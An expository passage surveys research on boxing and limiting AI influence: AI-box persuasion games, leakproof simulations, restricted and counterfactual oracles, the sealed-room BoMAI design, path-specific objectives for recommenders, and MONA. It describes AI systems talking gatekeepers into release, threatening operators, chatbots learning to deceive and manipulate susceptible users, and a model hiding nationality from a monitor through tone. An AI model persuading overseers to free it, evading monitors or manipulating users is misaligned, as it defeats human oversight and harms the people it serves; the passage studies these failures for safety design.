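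With an oracle, the bigger worry is the channel that people leave open on purpose.

### The AI-box games

In 2002 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was arguing with people who thought an AI would be safe in a sealed computer with a single text line to its programmers, because they could always refuse to let it out. Yudkowsky replied that an AI much cleverer than the programmers would make them *want* to let it out. Neither side could convince the other, so they acted out the scenario.

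One person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, and they talk by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper can argue, ignore good arguments or drop out of character, but has to keep talking. The AI player can lie freely but can't offer anything real, such as money, and can't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI. If the AI is still in its box at the end, the AI player pays the gatekeeper. The amount at stake was $10 in the first game, in March 2002, and $20 in the second, that July. Yudkowsky wrote most of these rules down only after the second game, but says he followed the AI player's rules in both.

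The gatekeeper released the AI both times. Other people then offered thousands of dollars if Yudkowsky could persuade them too. Yudkowsky played three more games, won the first, lost the next two and stopped.

Other players have had mixed results. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, by the forum user Tuxedage, reports one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. Tuxedage then played the AI against two more gatekeepers to find out whether the win in that role had been luck, and lost both games. One of them lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words, with $300 at stake for playing and $750 if the AI won. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* gives a gatekeeper's account of a game the AI won.

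It's hard to say how much these games prove, because the players agree to reveal only the result. Yudkowsky wanted to stop people from reading the winning argument and deciding that it wouldn't have worked on them. That's a reasonable worry, but the secrecy also means nobody else can tell whether a gatekeeper gave in to an argument or agreed to report a release to draw attention to the danger. Yudkowsky's two defeats count somewhat against collusion, since someone fixing the games would be unlikely to lose the expensive ones on purpose.

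If the reports are honest, they do refute the claim that nobody who has firmly decided to say no can be talked out of it by text. One case is enough for that. They tell us very little about how often it would happen. Three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and that calculation treats the gatekeepers as a random sample, which they weren't. The gatekeeper who lost the third of Yudkowsky's games had gone in meaning to be indifferent to the stakes. This player later said that Yudkowsky probably couldn't beat anyone with a real reason to win, and still supports keeping AIs in boxes. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems about right. (Controlled experiments on persuasion by text are much more informative.)

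The games also differ from a real case in ways that could make a real gatekeeper either less or more likely to give in. A real gatekeeper would have far more to lose by giving in. But the AI player was only human and had nothing real to offer. If a player in the AI's role announces a cure for cancer, the gatekeeper has to accept within the game that it works, but no patient gets better, whereas a real oracle might have the cure.

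An AI can also have a great deal of influence without anyone releasing it. Under the rules of Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, the AI doesn't win if the gatekeeper accepts its plans for a nanotechnology factory, even though Yudkowsky says a real AI could obviously use something like that to get loose. It also doesn't win if the gatekeeper keeps it locked up but goes home with completely different political opinions. A rule meant to limit influence would have failed in both cases.

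### A body inside a simulation

Perhaps it is a mistake to let the AI talk to anyone. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered building advanced AIs inside a simulated world, where they could have bodies and act freely while people watched from outside. He called the ideal version leakproof because nothing the AIs did inside it could affect anything outside.

Part of the reason was that Chalmers thought physical bodies were especially dangerous. An AI with a robot body would compete with people for space and energy, and could hurt them directly. Someone proposing the embodied restriction has to think that bodies make AI safer. These views don't strictly contradict each other, because Chalmers was worried about physical force and the restriction is about persuasion, but anyone who adopts the restriction has to accept the physical risk.

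Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof world was impossible, or at least pointless. An AI that has no effect on people is no use to them, so they must at least look at it, and looking lets information out. For the same reason, no AI worth building could satisfy noninterference.

The AI could exploit this without a conversation. If it understood human psychology well enough, it could behave in its own world in ways that made the people watching want to let it out, for example by acting out a life of terrible suffering. This would require knowing something about us, so Chalmers thought the simulation should also keep information from getting in. But people design the simulated world, and an intelligent inhabitant could learn about them from the design. Chalmers expected that a sufficiently capable AI that wanted to leave would almost certainly get out.

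The people watching this AI see only what its simulated body does. If on-screen characters count as embodied agents, the AI already meets the restriction to embodied agents, yet if Chalmers is right, it could still persuade people to let it out without using words. That seems a good reason to count only physical robots as embodied agents.

Chalmers still recommended running early, less capable AIs in simulations, because this gives people time to study a system before deciding whether to connect it to anything.

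### A short list of answers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke start from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. At least one of the oracle's possible answers would eventually lead to its release, and release earns it the highest possible reward. Under these assumptions, an oracle free to say anything will give that answer. They propose two ways around this.

The simpler one is to write the possible answers in advance. With five companies on the list, it works like this:

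1. People write down five answers they are confident are harmless, in this case the companies' names.
2. The oracle names the company whose shares it expects to do best over the next week.
3. People read the answer and act on it if they like.
4. A week later they rank the companies. If the oracle's choice came in at rank *r*, its reward is (5 − *r*)/4, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and 0 for last. The episode then ends.

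The oracle has to maximize only the reward for its current answer. If it also tried to maximize later rewards, it could give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together.

A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits of information, so a choice among five carries at most about 2.3 bits. That is about half of the 4.7 bits that a letter picked freely from the alphabet can carry, and too little for an argument that could persuade a gatekeeper.

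But bits measure how many different messages can get through, and a message can matter enormously even if it is one of only two possible ones. Suppose Petrov had asked an oracle whether the missiles were real and received a one-bit answer. If he would have passed on the report after a "yes" and withheld it after a "no", the oracle's choice of answer changes the chance of his reporting from 0 to 1, the largest possible influence on that decision. Lampson's idea of limiting a channel's capacity makes more sense for secrets, since a spy who gets two bits of a long document has learned almost nothing.

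The oracle can also make its own answer come true. Suppose that without a prediction, the five companies' shares would rise by 4%, 3%, 2%, 1% and 0%. If investors respond to the oracle by pushing up the company it names by half a percentage point, naming the first company is still the only way to get full marks. If they push it up by five points, whichever company the oracle names will finish first. The oracle then gets full marks for any answer, so the reward no longer gives it a reason to pick the company that would have done best without a prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the worst questions for this kind of oracle are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely. They recommend questions whose best answer stays the same after people read the oracle's answer. That's sensible advice, but people can only follow it if they know in advance how they will react.

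Asking more questions can defeat a limit on how much an oracle may say. Suppose people believe that any five-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if people can't check the first half until they have the second, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both benefit when someone reads the whole message. Splitting the answer is safe only if people can score the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second.

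Nobody knows how long the shortest dangerous message is, and it presumably depends on who is reading.

### Answers that nobody reads

The other proposal is what Armstrong and O'Rourke call a counterfactual oracle, which can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. The answer can be any length.

Someone asks for a number that a machine can check later, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle produces an answer. A random draw then decides what happens to it. Usually, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only afterwards do people see the answer. Occasionally, perhaps one time in a hundred, there is an "erasure". People never see the answer, and an automatic system stores it, waits for the real figure and scores the oracle on how close it came. In symbols, the reward is

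*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I* is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true figure, *o* is the oracle's answer and *S* is a scoring rule that gives the best average score to an honest estimate. One such rule subtracts the square of the error. An answer that persuades someone to release the oracle earns nothing, because it works only if someone reads it, and the reward is then zero.

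To see what this prevents, imagine asking an oracle how likely a bank is to fail this month. If nobody hears a prediction, or if the oracle announces 2%, the chance is 2%. If it announces 99%, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance really does become 99%. The table gives the average squared error for each answer, so lower is better:

| Answer | Scored when people read it | Scored only when nobody does |
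|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.96 |

An ordinary oracle scored on accuracy does better by causing the bank run, because an almost certain failure is easier to predict than a slightly uncertain survival. The counterfactual oracle answers 2%. Making erasures rare doesn't change its answer, because it shrinks the average penalty for every possible answer by the same factor.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried a small version with a simple neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6, with a prediction of 6, therefore made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network learned to predict almost perfectly what companies would make if nobody saw its predictions, but it was consistently wrong about companies whose predictions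 people had seen. An oracle trained to be right when people were reading would have predicted 10.5 for the same company, because seeing that prediction would have raised the profit to 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future risks, we often hope the prediction will help us stop it from coming true. For example, an oracle's warning that a dam will burst is useful if it leads engineers to repair the dam in time. But an oracle rewarded for accurate predictions would have a reason to word the warning so that nobody acted on it.

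However, the oracle occasionally has to issue a warning that nobody sees, and the dam bursts. People can't avoid this by asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might take this into account and predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. Questions about what to do are also awkward. If someone asks whether a medical treatment will work, the oracle learns nothing useful unless people test the treatment after an erasure. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which the erasures happen only inside the model that the AI uses for planning. No real warnings are lost, but the answers then depend on how well that model represents a world in which nobody reads them.

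A counterfactual oracle, like the indifferent butler, has no motive to influence people but may still influence them a great deal. If it honestly estimated the bank's chance of failure at 30%, announcing that estimate might well start the run. The method also suits single answers much better than conversation. A robot's next remark depends on how the person responded to its last one, so there can be no unheard version of the conversation for a machine to score.

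### The sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, a design in which the AI talks with a person who is locked in a room. "Myopic" means the AI tries to maximise its reward only for the current session.

An operator enters a room containing the AI's screen, and the door locks. The AI prints text, and the operator types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. If the operator presses the button to leave, the session ends before the door opens, and the AI gets zero for every remaining step. Suppose the AI has earned 0.5 on each of 60 steps when the operator presses the button. Its total stays at 30 whatever the operator does outside, even if the operator helps it take over the world. Nothing that happens outside can improve the AI's score, so it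 has no reason to cause anything there.

The room has to stop the *operator* from sending information out during the session. Cohen and colleagues describe a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between them and a cage that blocks radio waves. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows everything up. They consider this a smaller occupational hazard than coal miners face. They also consider whether someone outside could follow the operator's movements by detecting neutrinos, and conclude that a human body blocks too few of them. They think a large company could afford all this. Ordinary isolation is much weaker and has already failed in practice, as the AI evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026.

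Even in a perfect room, the AI has to work out for itself what its reward depends on. It might suppose that the reward is whatever number the operator typed, or whatever number ends up in the computer's memory. Under the second theory, it could gain by tricking the operator into having someone change that number later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both theories fit everything the AI has seen.

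Cohen and colleagues' solution relies on the second theory needing more memory, because to predict its reward under that theory, the AI has to keep track of the outside world as well as the room. They make the AI favour theories that need little memory during a session by multiplying a theory's starting weight by a number β, between 0 and 1, for each extra unit of memory it needs. If a theory needs ten extra units, a β of 0.5 cuts its starting weight to about a thousandth, and a β of 0.1 cuts it to a ten-billionth.

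They call a theory benign if, according to it, the reward doesn't depend on anything outside the room that the AI's actions in that session have caused. The theorem is

lim (β → 0) P(from some session onwards, the AI's preferred theory is always benign) = 1.

With a harsh enough memory penalty, people can make it as likely as they want that the AI eventually stops caring about the outside world permanently. Another theorem shows that the AI also eventually earns at least as much reward as a human expert who chooses some of its early actions.

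The safety result depends on several assumptions:

- The true theory of the world is among those the AI considers. To ensure this, it has to consider so many that no real computer could run it.
- Every theory that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory than the true one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.
- No information leaves the room until the session is over.

The assumption about memory is the least certain. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a two-legged robot walk, and found that good programs for larger tasks tended to use wider neural networks. As they say, this evidence is only preliminary. The tasks were unrelated, while the theorem requires comparing a model of a room with a model of the same room plus the world around it.

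The theorem also puts no bound on how long "eventually" is. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the AI will quickly learn that an open door means no more reward, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This is plausible but isn't part of the proof, and people would know least about the AI in the early sessions.

### What the operator takes home

This design satisfies the fixed-body condition for everyone outside the room, because once we fix what the operator does after leaving, nothing else about the AI's behaviour affects them. If a human acting for an AI counts as an embodied agent, the sealed room is a detailed plan for an AI that influences the public only through a body.

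The safety comes from timing, because the AI's reward is final before the operator goes anywhere. Cohen and colleagues say explicitly that the operator is not a safety measure and is there only because no program can judge tasks such as proposing a good research agenda. A robot butler's reward usually depends on what happens after it acts, so the theorem gives no reason to think that robots moving among the public are safe.

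Confinement doesn't protect the operator either. The AI's only reward is a series of numbers the operator types, so it has every reason to influence the operator by whatever means work. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it will aim for answers that convince the operator, and that these will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell right answers from wrong ones. They don't consider this kind of failure dangerous, and conclude that people can safely find the mistakes and learn from them. After a wrong answer, a team can go back in, ask the AI for the best argument against its next proposal, and become better judges. This works when somebody notices the error in time. But a convincing drug design might not be found faulty until it harms patients, and a subtle change in the operator's political views might never be noticed.

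They take blackmail more seriously. The AI could threaten to cause a disaster outside unless the operator gives it high rewards. They reply that the AI can act outside only by making the operator "its agent", knowingly or unknowingly, so an operator who receives a threat can defeat it by going home and doing nothing. This defence is weaker when the operator is an unknowing agent, because someone who doesn't realise that advice is harmful won't know to do nothing. Always doing nothing would be safe, but then there would be no point in asking the AI anything.

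A later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), includes two variants meant to produce correct answers, not just convincing ones. In the first, two AIs share the room and argue over a yes-or-no question. One gets the reward if the operator decides on "yes" and the other if the operator decides on "no". Both lose if the door opens early. The debate is meant to make false arguments less convincing, since an equally clever opponent should be trying to refute them.

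The second variant rewards the AI for making the operator better at predicting things. At the end of a session, the operator reads a description of an event, such as a drug passing its trial, and enters its probability. If the operator says 80% and the drug passes, the AI's score is log 0.8, or about −0.22. If the drug fails, the score is log 0.2, or about −1.61. The AI does best by leaving the operator with accurate beliefs, and its design stops it from treating the events as something it could rig. The sealed room is still necessary because without it the AI would have a reason to seize power and replace the operator with a better forecaster.

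This design comes closer than the others to rewarding an AI for good influence, but the score covers only questions that someone asks and that eventually have a clear answer. The AI could teach an operator to predict the results of drug trials very accurately and still leave the operator with false beliefs about anything no one asks about.

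## Training an AI without an incentive to change people

The sealed room suits an AI that answers questions for one operator at a time, but nobody could run a recommender system that way. Recommenders choose which posts, videos or articles people see next, and a large one does this for millions of people at once. Developers commonly reward these systems for clicks, which a system can increase by learning what its users like or by changing what they like. Developers who want the system to learn users' tastes without changing them can't just close a channel, because the same posts that reveal tastes also change them. They can try to design the reward so that changing people's tastes doesn't increase it.

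### Following the arrows

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse this problem with a causal influence diagram, a drawing in which arrows show what directly affects what. The diagram marks which part is the system's decision and which part is its score. For a recommender, the decision is which posts to show and the score is the number of clicks. Two routes connect them:

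posts → clicks

posts → opinions → clicks

The developers want the upper route, because people click on posts that interest them. On the lower route, the posts change the user's opinions, which then change the clicks. For example, polarising posts might make someone's clicks easier to predict.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an incentive to control something exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to the score. Whether a particular system actually has the incentive depends on the numbers. Cutting either arrow on the lower route would remove the incentive. Developers can't cut those arrows in the real world, because posts do change opinions, but they can cut them in the calculation that produces the score.

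### Holding taste at a default

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a general way to do this. Developers pick a default action and work out what the user's taste would have been after it. They then score every possible action as if taste had taken that value. In symbols, an ordinary system gets *U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*)) for an action *a*, where *Z*(*a*) is the taste that follows the action and *U* is the expected number of clicks. Under a path-specific objective it gets

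*U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*)),

where *ā* is the default action.

In an invented example, a news site shows a user one item a day for two days. The user has a 0.6 chance of clicking on a moderate item and a 0.5 chance of clicking on a sensational one. Seeing a sensational item on the first day raises the chance of clicking on a sensational item on the second day to 0.9 and changes nothing else. On the second day, the system shows whichever kind the user is more likely to click. The default is to show a moderate item on the first day.

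| First item | Expected clicks, ordinary scoring | Expected clicks, taste held at its default |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Sensational | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 |

An ordinary system starts with a sensational item, giving up 0.1 of a click on the first day to gain 0.3 on the second. The path-specific score keeps the user's chance of clicking a sensational item at 0.5 on the second day, whatever happened on the first. Under this score, starting with a sensational item loses 0.1 of a click and gains nothing, so a system that maximizes it starts with the moderate item.

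This design resembles Armstrong's indifferent butler and the counterfactual oracle, which is scored only when nobody reads its answer. None of these designs penalises changes in people. A recommender that lost points whenever someone's tastes changed would have a reason to keep people as they are, perhaps by hiding a good argument from them.

Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for parts of the world they call delicate, such as political beliefs, which are easy to damage on purpose and hard to write a reward for. A developer could reward a recommender for giving its users the right political beliefs, but would have to decide what those are. It seems better to give the system no incentive to change users' beliefs.

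### What the method leaves in place

Suppose the user's chance of clicking a sensational item on the first day is 0.7 instead of 0.5. With taste held at its default, starting with a sensational item now scores 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, and starting with a moderate one scores 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. The system shows the sensational item because the user is more likely to click it on the first day. The user's taste shifts to 0.9 as before, even though the system had no incentive to change it.

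Farquhar and colleagues say the method is safe only if what it protects is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others push them in many directions. This argument is less convincing for someone who gets most of their news from one feed.

The developers also have to list everything that needs protecting. Suppose seeing a sensational item also makes the user anxious, and an anxious user visits the site twice the next day. If the developers protected taste but forgot about anxiety, starting with a sensational item would score 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.7, and the system would go back to showing it first.

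The choice of default can also lead the system to a worse plan. Suppose the site has to commission the second day's item on the first day, and the developers have made the sensational item the default. The score is then calculated as if the user had seen a sensational item on the first day, which gives a 0.9 chance of a click on a sensational item the next day. The plan with the highest score, 1.5, is to show a moderate item today and commission a sensational one for tomorrow. But the real user will have seen only a moderate item, so the chance of a click tomorrow is 0.5. The system gets 1.1 clicks on average, when it could have had 1.2.

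One natural default is how the user's taste would have developed without the recommender. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggest predicting this before launch, using a model of users trained on records of past behaviour. However, earlier recommendations helped to produce those records. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment, argues that if a system underestimates someone's interest in a topic, it rarely shows them that topic and so gets little evidence that it was wrong. Even a temporary change to the feed can then have lasting effects, because the system learns from how people respond to it.

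A deeper problem is that the path-specific score depends on how a user who saw the sensational item would behave with the taste of a user who hadn't. Nobody can observe such a person, and Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally can't identify these effects beyond a single step. A simulation can calculate them, but the score is then only as accurate as the simulation.

### Every route except the body

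The same calculation could train an AI to respect the embodied restriction. In the fixed-body condition, *b* is what the robot does, *a* is everything else the AI does, and *H* is the person's response. Developers would protect every route from *a* to the person and leave the route from *b* open. They would score the AI on

P(*H* | do(*a*₀), do(*b*)),

which is how the person would respond to the robot's actual behaviour if the AI had otherwise done some default *a*₀.

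Suppose the default in the kettle shop is the first email, and each sale earns one point. Whichever email the AI sends, its score is calculated as if the chance of a sale were 0.3. The second email actually raises that chance to 0.4 when the robot mentions the kettle, but the AI gains nothing from the increase. It will still send the second email if that one is slightly cheaper to send. The customer is then more likely to buy a kettle if the robot mentions it, so the AI has broken the fixed-body condition without having an incentive to do so.

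The developer's choice of default email also determines whether the robot has a reason to mention the kettle. If the first email is the default, the chance of a sale is 0.3 whether or not the robot mentions the kettle, so the AI gains nothing by doing so. If the second email is the default, mentioning it raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.4.

For other kinds of work, this weaker guarantee is an advantage. Taken literally, the fixed-body condition would stop an AI from trading wheat. An AI whose score doesn't depend on how shoppers react to the price of bread could still trade, but it would have no reason to trade *in order to* change what they eat. Farquhar and colleagues give market prices as an example of something delicate, since moving them deliberately may be illegal. Scoring an AI this way comes close to a rule against directed influence, and developers could do it without reading the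 AI's intentions, because they control the score.

This training doesn't restrain what an agent does through its body. In another of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short one earns 10, but a person standing beside a river is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. If the developers protect the person's position, the agent is scored as if the person were still blocking the path, so it takes the long route. In the embodied version, the developers remove the incentive only for influence that doesn't go through the body, so a robot would still have an incentive to push. It might also have more incentive than before to argue with, flatter and pester people in person, because persuading them by email no longer earns points.

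The agent also responds to the actual state of the world. If it knocks the person into the river by accident, it then takes the short way. A recommender trained like this would likewise keep recommending sensational items to someone who had already acquired a taste for them.

### A simulated news site

An incentive can reappear even if nobody changes the score. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden when a system does not act on it. For example, a recommender that learns only from today's clicks does not learn how today's posts affect tomorrow's users. They asked whether a different training procedure could reveal the incentive.

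The first test was a very simple game that a learner plays against its past self. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. Since the learner is meant to maximize only its score in the current round, it should never cooperate. Cooperation is the bad result here because it represents giving up clicks today to get more profitable users tomorrow.

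Ordinary learners almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that had been cooperating tended to score higher at each comparison, so the training copied them more often. Large populations often ended up cooperating, although each learner was still optimizing only for the current round. Another common algorithm failed in three of five runs even without population-based training. Its past and present choices tended to match, which made cooperation look more rewarding than it was.

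Their simulated news site had several types of user, who became more interested in whatever topic the recommender put at the top and came back more often if they already liked it. Krueger and colleagues compared 20 runs with population-based training and 20 without, using 20 recommenders in each population. Population-based training made predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users faster. The site typically ended up with a single type of user after a few hundred steps. The additional shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak systems are poor evidence about what stronger ones will do.

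The drift in tastes was built into the simulation, so the result doesn't show how easily real readers change. It does show that inspecting a system's score isn't enough to rule out an incentive to change people, because the training procedure also affects whether the system has one.

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner would benefit from any investment it made. This worked well in the simple game but not on the news site. Two years later, Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific scoring in 100 runs of the same news-site simulation. It slowed the drift in tastes with little effect on accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. But tastes still drifted, as they did even when the recommender picked topics at random, because the simulated users came to like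 whatever they saw. An accurate recommender speeds up the drift even without an incentive to do so, because it shows people the same topic repeatedly.

Users can also limit how recommendations change their opinions. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting. In the model, the recommendations eventually stop affecting these users' opinions directly, and under some conditions the users are better off despite seeing less content. This relies on people noticing the drift and wanting to stop it.

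### Chatbots rated by their users

Chatbots raise the same problem when developers train them on ratings from the people who use them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. They started with a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings, let it talk to more users, and repeated the process. They used 128,000 opening prompts in four settings:

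| Setting | What the simulated user wanted | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | A ticket, though the booking tool had failed | Say that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
| Politics | An answer to a loaded question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

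The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the advice setting, the chatbot changed what users did. In the therapy and politics settings, it mostly earned approval by telling people what they already wanted to hear. Holding users' tastes at a default wouldn't have removed the incentive to do this, because the approval didn't depend on changing their tastes.

Not everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging a drug habit, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with mostly sensible users. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions of susceptible users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to recognise, but Williams and colleagues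 report that the exact clue didn't matter.

Comparing averages is a poor way to detect this kind of influence. If a chatbot raises the chance of a harmful choice by 50 percentage points among 2% of its users, the average over all users rises by only one point. As with the two emails in the kettle shop, only a very large trial would detect a gap that small, and it still wouldn't show who was affected. The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so those tests didn't catch the problem either.

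Attempts to fix the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop it in the therapy setting, even when they made up to 75% of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking if they really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter was worse at recognising that.

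Williams and colleagues found similar effects in larger models (up to 27 billion parameters), but ran no experiments with real users. The experiments therefore show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how common it is. The basic arrangement is realistic, though. According to *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), developers repeatedly retrain many models on new batches of user feedback, and a small amount of malicious feedback can make a model repeat false information to other users. A robot trained on customer ratings would have the same incentive as these chatbots, and could also see how its customers react.

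### Whose preferences should count

In the cases so far, the developers knew what they wanted to protect. Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that there may be no neutral way to score an AI that can change someone's preferences.

In one example, Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and is glad to see more. He rates the first one −100 and each later one +100. These ratings cancel out over two steps, so from the third step onwards, a system that adds up Bob's ratings does better by converting him. Before the change, Bob would want the system never to do this, but afterwards he would want it always to do so.

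The numbers that describe Bob could also describe someone who dreads running, takes it up because an AI coach keeps nagging, and comes to love it. The mathematics therefore gives no grounds for discounting the later Bob but not the later runner.

Any score has to use somebody's preferences, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose them:

| Preferences used to score the AI | What can go wrong |
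|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The AI converts Bob |
| Those the person has at the end | The AI converts Bob, and his earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those the person had at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him one |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people improve their preferences, and may still change them for the worse |
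| Those at each moment, but with no influence on preferences allowed | Often the AI can do nothing |
| Those at this moment, for the next step only | The AI shows clickbait |
| One set that the developers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can move the person away from it |
| All possible sets, with none worse served than if the AI did nothing | Often the AI can do nothing |

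The fourth row is the closest to path-specific objectives. Another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows how it fails. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he would keep the ambition and never act on it. An AI that scores itself by the preferences he would have had without its influence encourages him to write, because that fulfills the ambition. Once he is a poet, he hates it, but the AI keeps him at it because its score still depends on the preferences he would have had if he had never tried. Satisfying those preferences changed what he wanted, even though the AI had no incentive to change it.

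The last row is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, which would allow an AI to influence a person only when every version of that person agrees that the result is at least as good as inaction. The two Bobs disagree about everything the AI might do, so under this proposal it can do nothing for him.

Carroll and colleagues argue that a few simple cases, even with numbers chosen to cause trouble, are enough to show that each objective *can* fail, and that real systems would also have to find out what people's preferences are. Their argument rules out a perfect formula, but they remain cautiously optimistic about building a decent assistant, because people help one another in acceptable ways all the time without a theory of whose preferences count.

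A rule about routes restricts how an AI reaches Bob without deciding which version of Bob is right. That question still comes up when someone trains the robot. If the robot's score comes from customers' ratings at the end of a visit, it falls in the second row of the table, just as an AI without a body would.

### Looking one step ahead

If an AI changes people because it expects to benefit later, perhaps it shouldn't plan so far ahead. In the two-day example, a system that counted only the first day's clicks would show the moderate item, which scores 0.6 that day, compared with 0.5 for the alternative.

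Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed this idea at Google DeepMind. An ordinary system trained by trial and error learns to maximise its current reward plus everything it expects to earn afterwards. Under MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, it maximises only

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The system can still learn to do things that pay off in the long run, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they are a good idea.

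In one of their experiments, a language model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the applicant using only the rewritten version. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's with suspicion, then based its decision on the tone. With MONA, it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its performance.

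The smuggling shows how hard it is to list every channel an AI could use. Without being told to, the model sent itself hidden messages in text that the monitor could read in full. A robot's tone of voice could presumably carry hidden messages too.

The overseer has to base its approval on a prediction of what will happen. When the researchers based approval on what actually happened after another copy of the model used the summary, the smuggling returned. The method is therefore limited by how well the overseer predicts. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested trained models as overseers in a small grid game, where an agent should push one box into a hole but can score twice by blocking a camera. In the original data, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary training and never under MONA with a perfect overseer. The agent didn't cheat with the best of Heath's trained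 overseers either, but it completed the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect one. Heath's training runs lasted at most about 3,000 steps, while the original experiments used around a million, so the agent may not have had time to learn.

MONA's main weakness in limiting influence on people is that a lot of influence is rewarded immediately. Farquhar and colleagues say that it can't fix flattery, because a single flattering answer earns a good rating right away. The system also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about how useful its action will be. The chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to manipulate users in conversations of only one or two turns.

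A short horizon can even make things worse. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the site some of the reader's trust later, and a system with a short horizon doesn't account for that loss. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. They conclude that no horizon removes every incentive to influence people. A short horizon removes the incentive to change someone gradually for a later reward, but it also leaves out slow harms that a long horizon would include.

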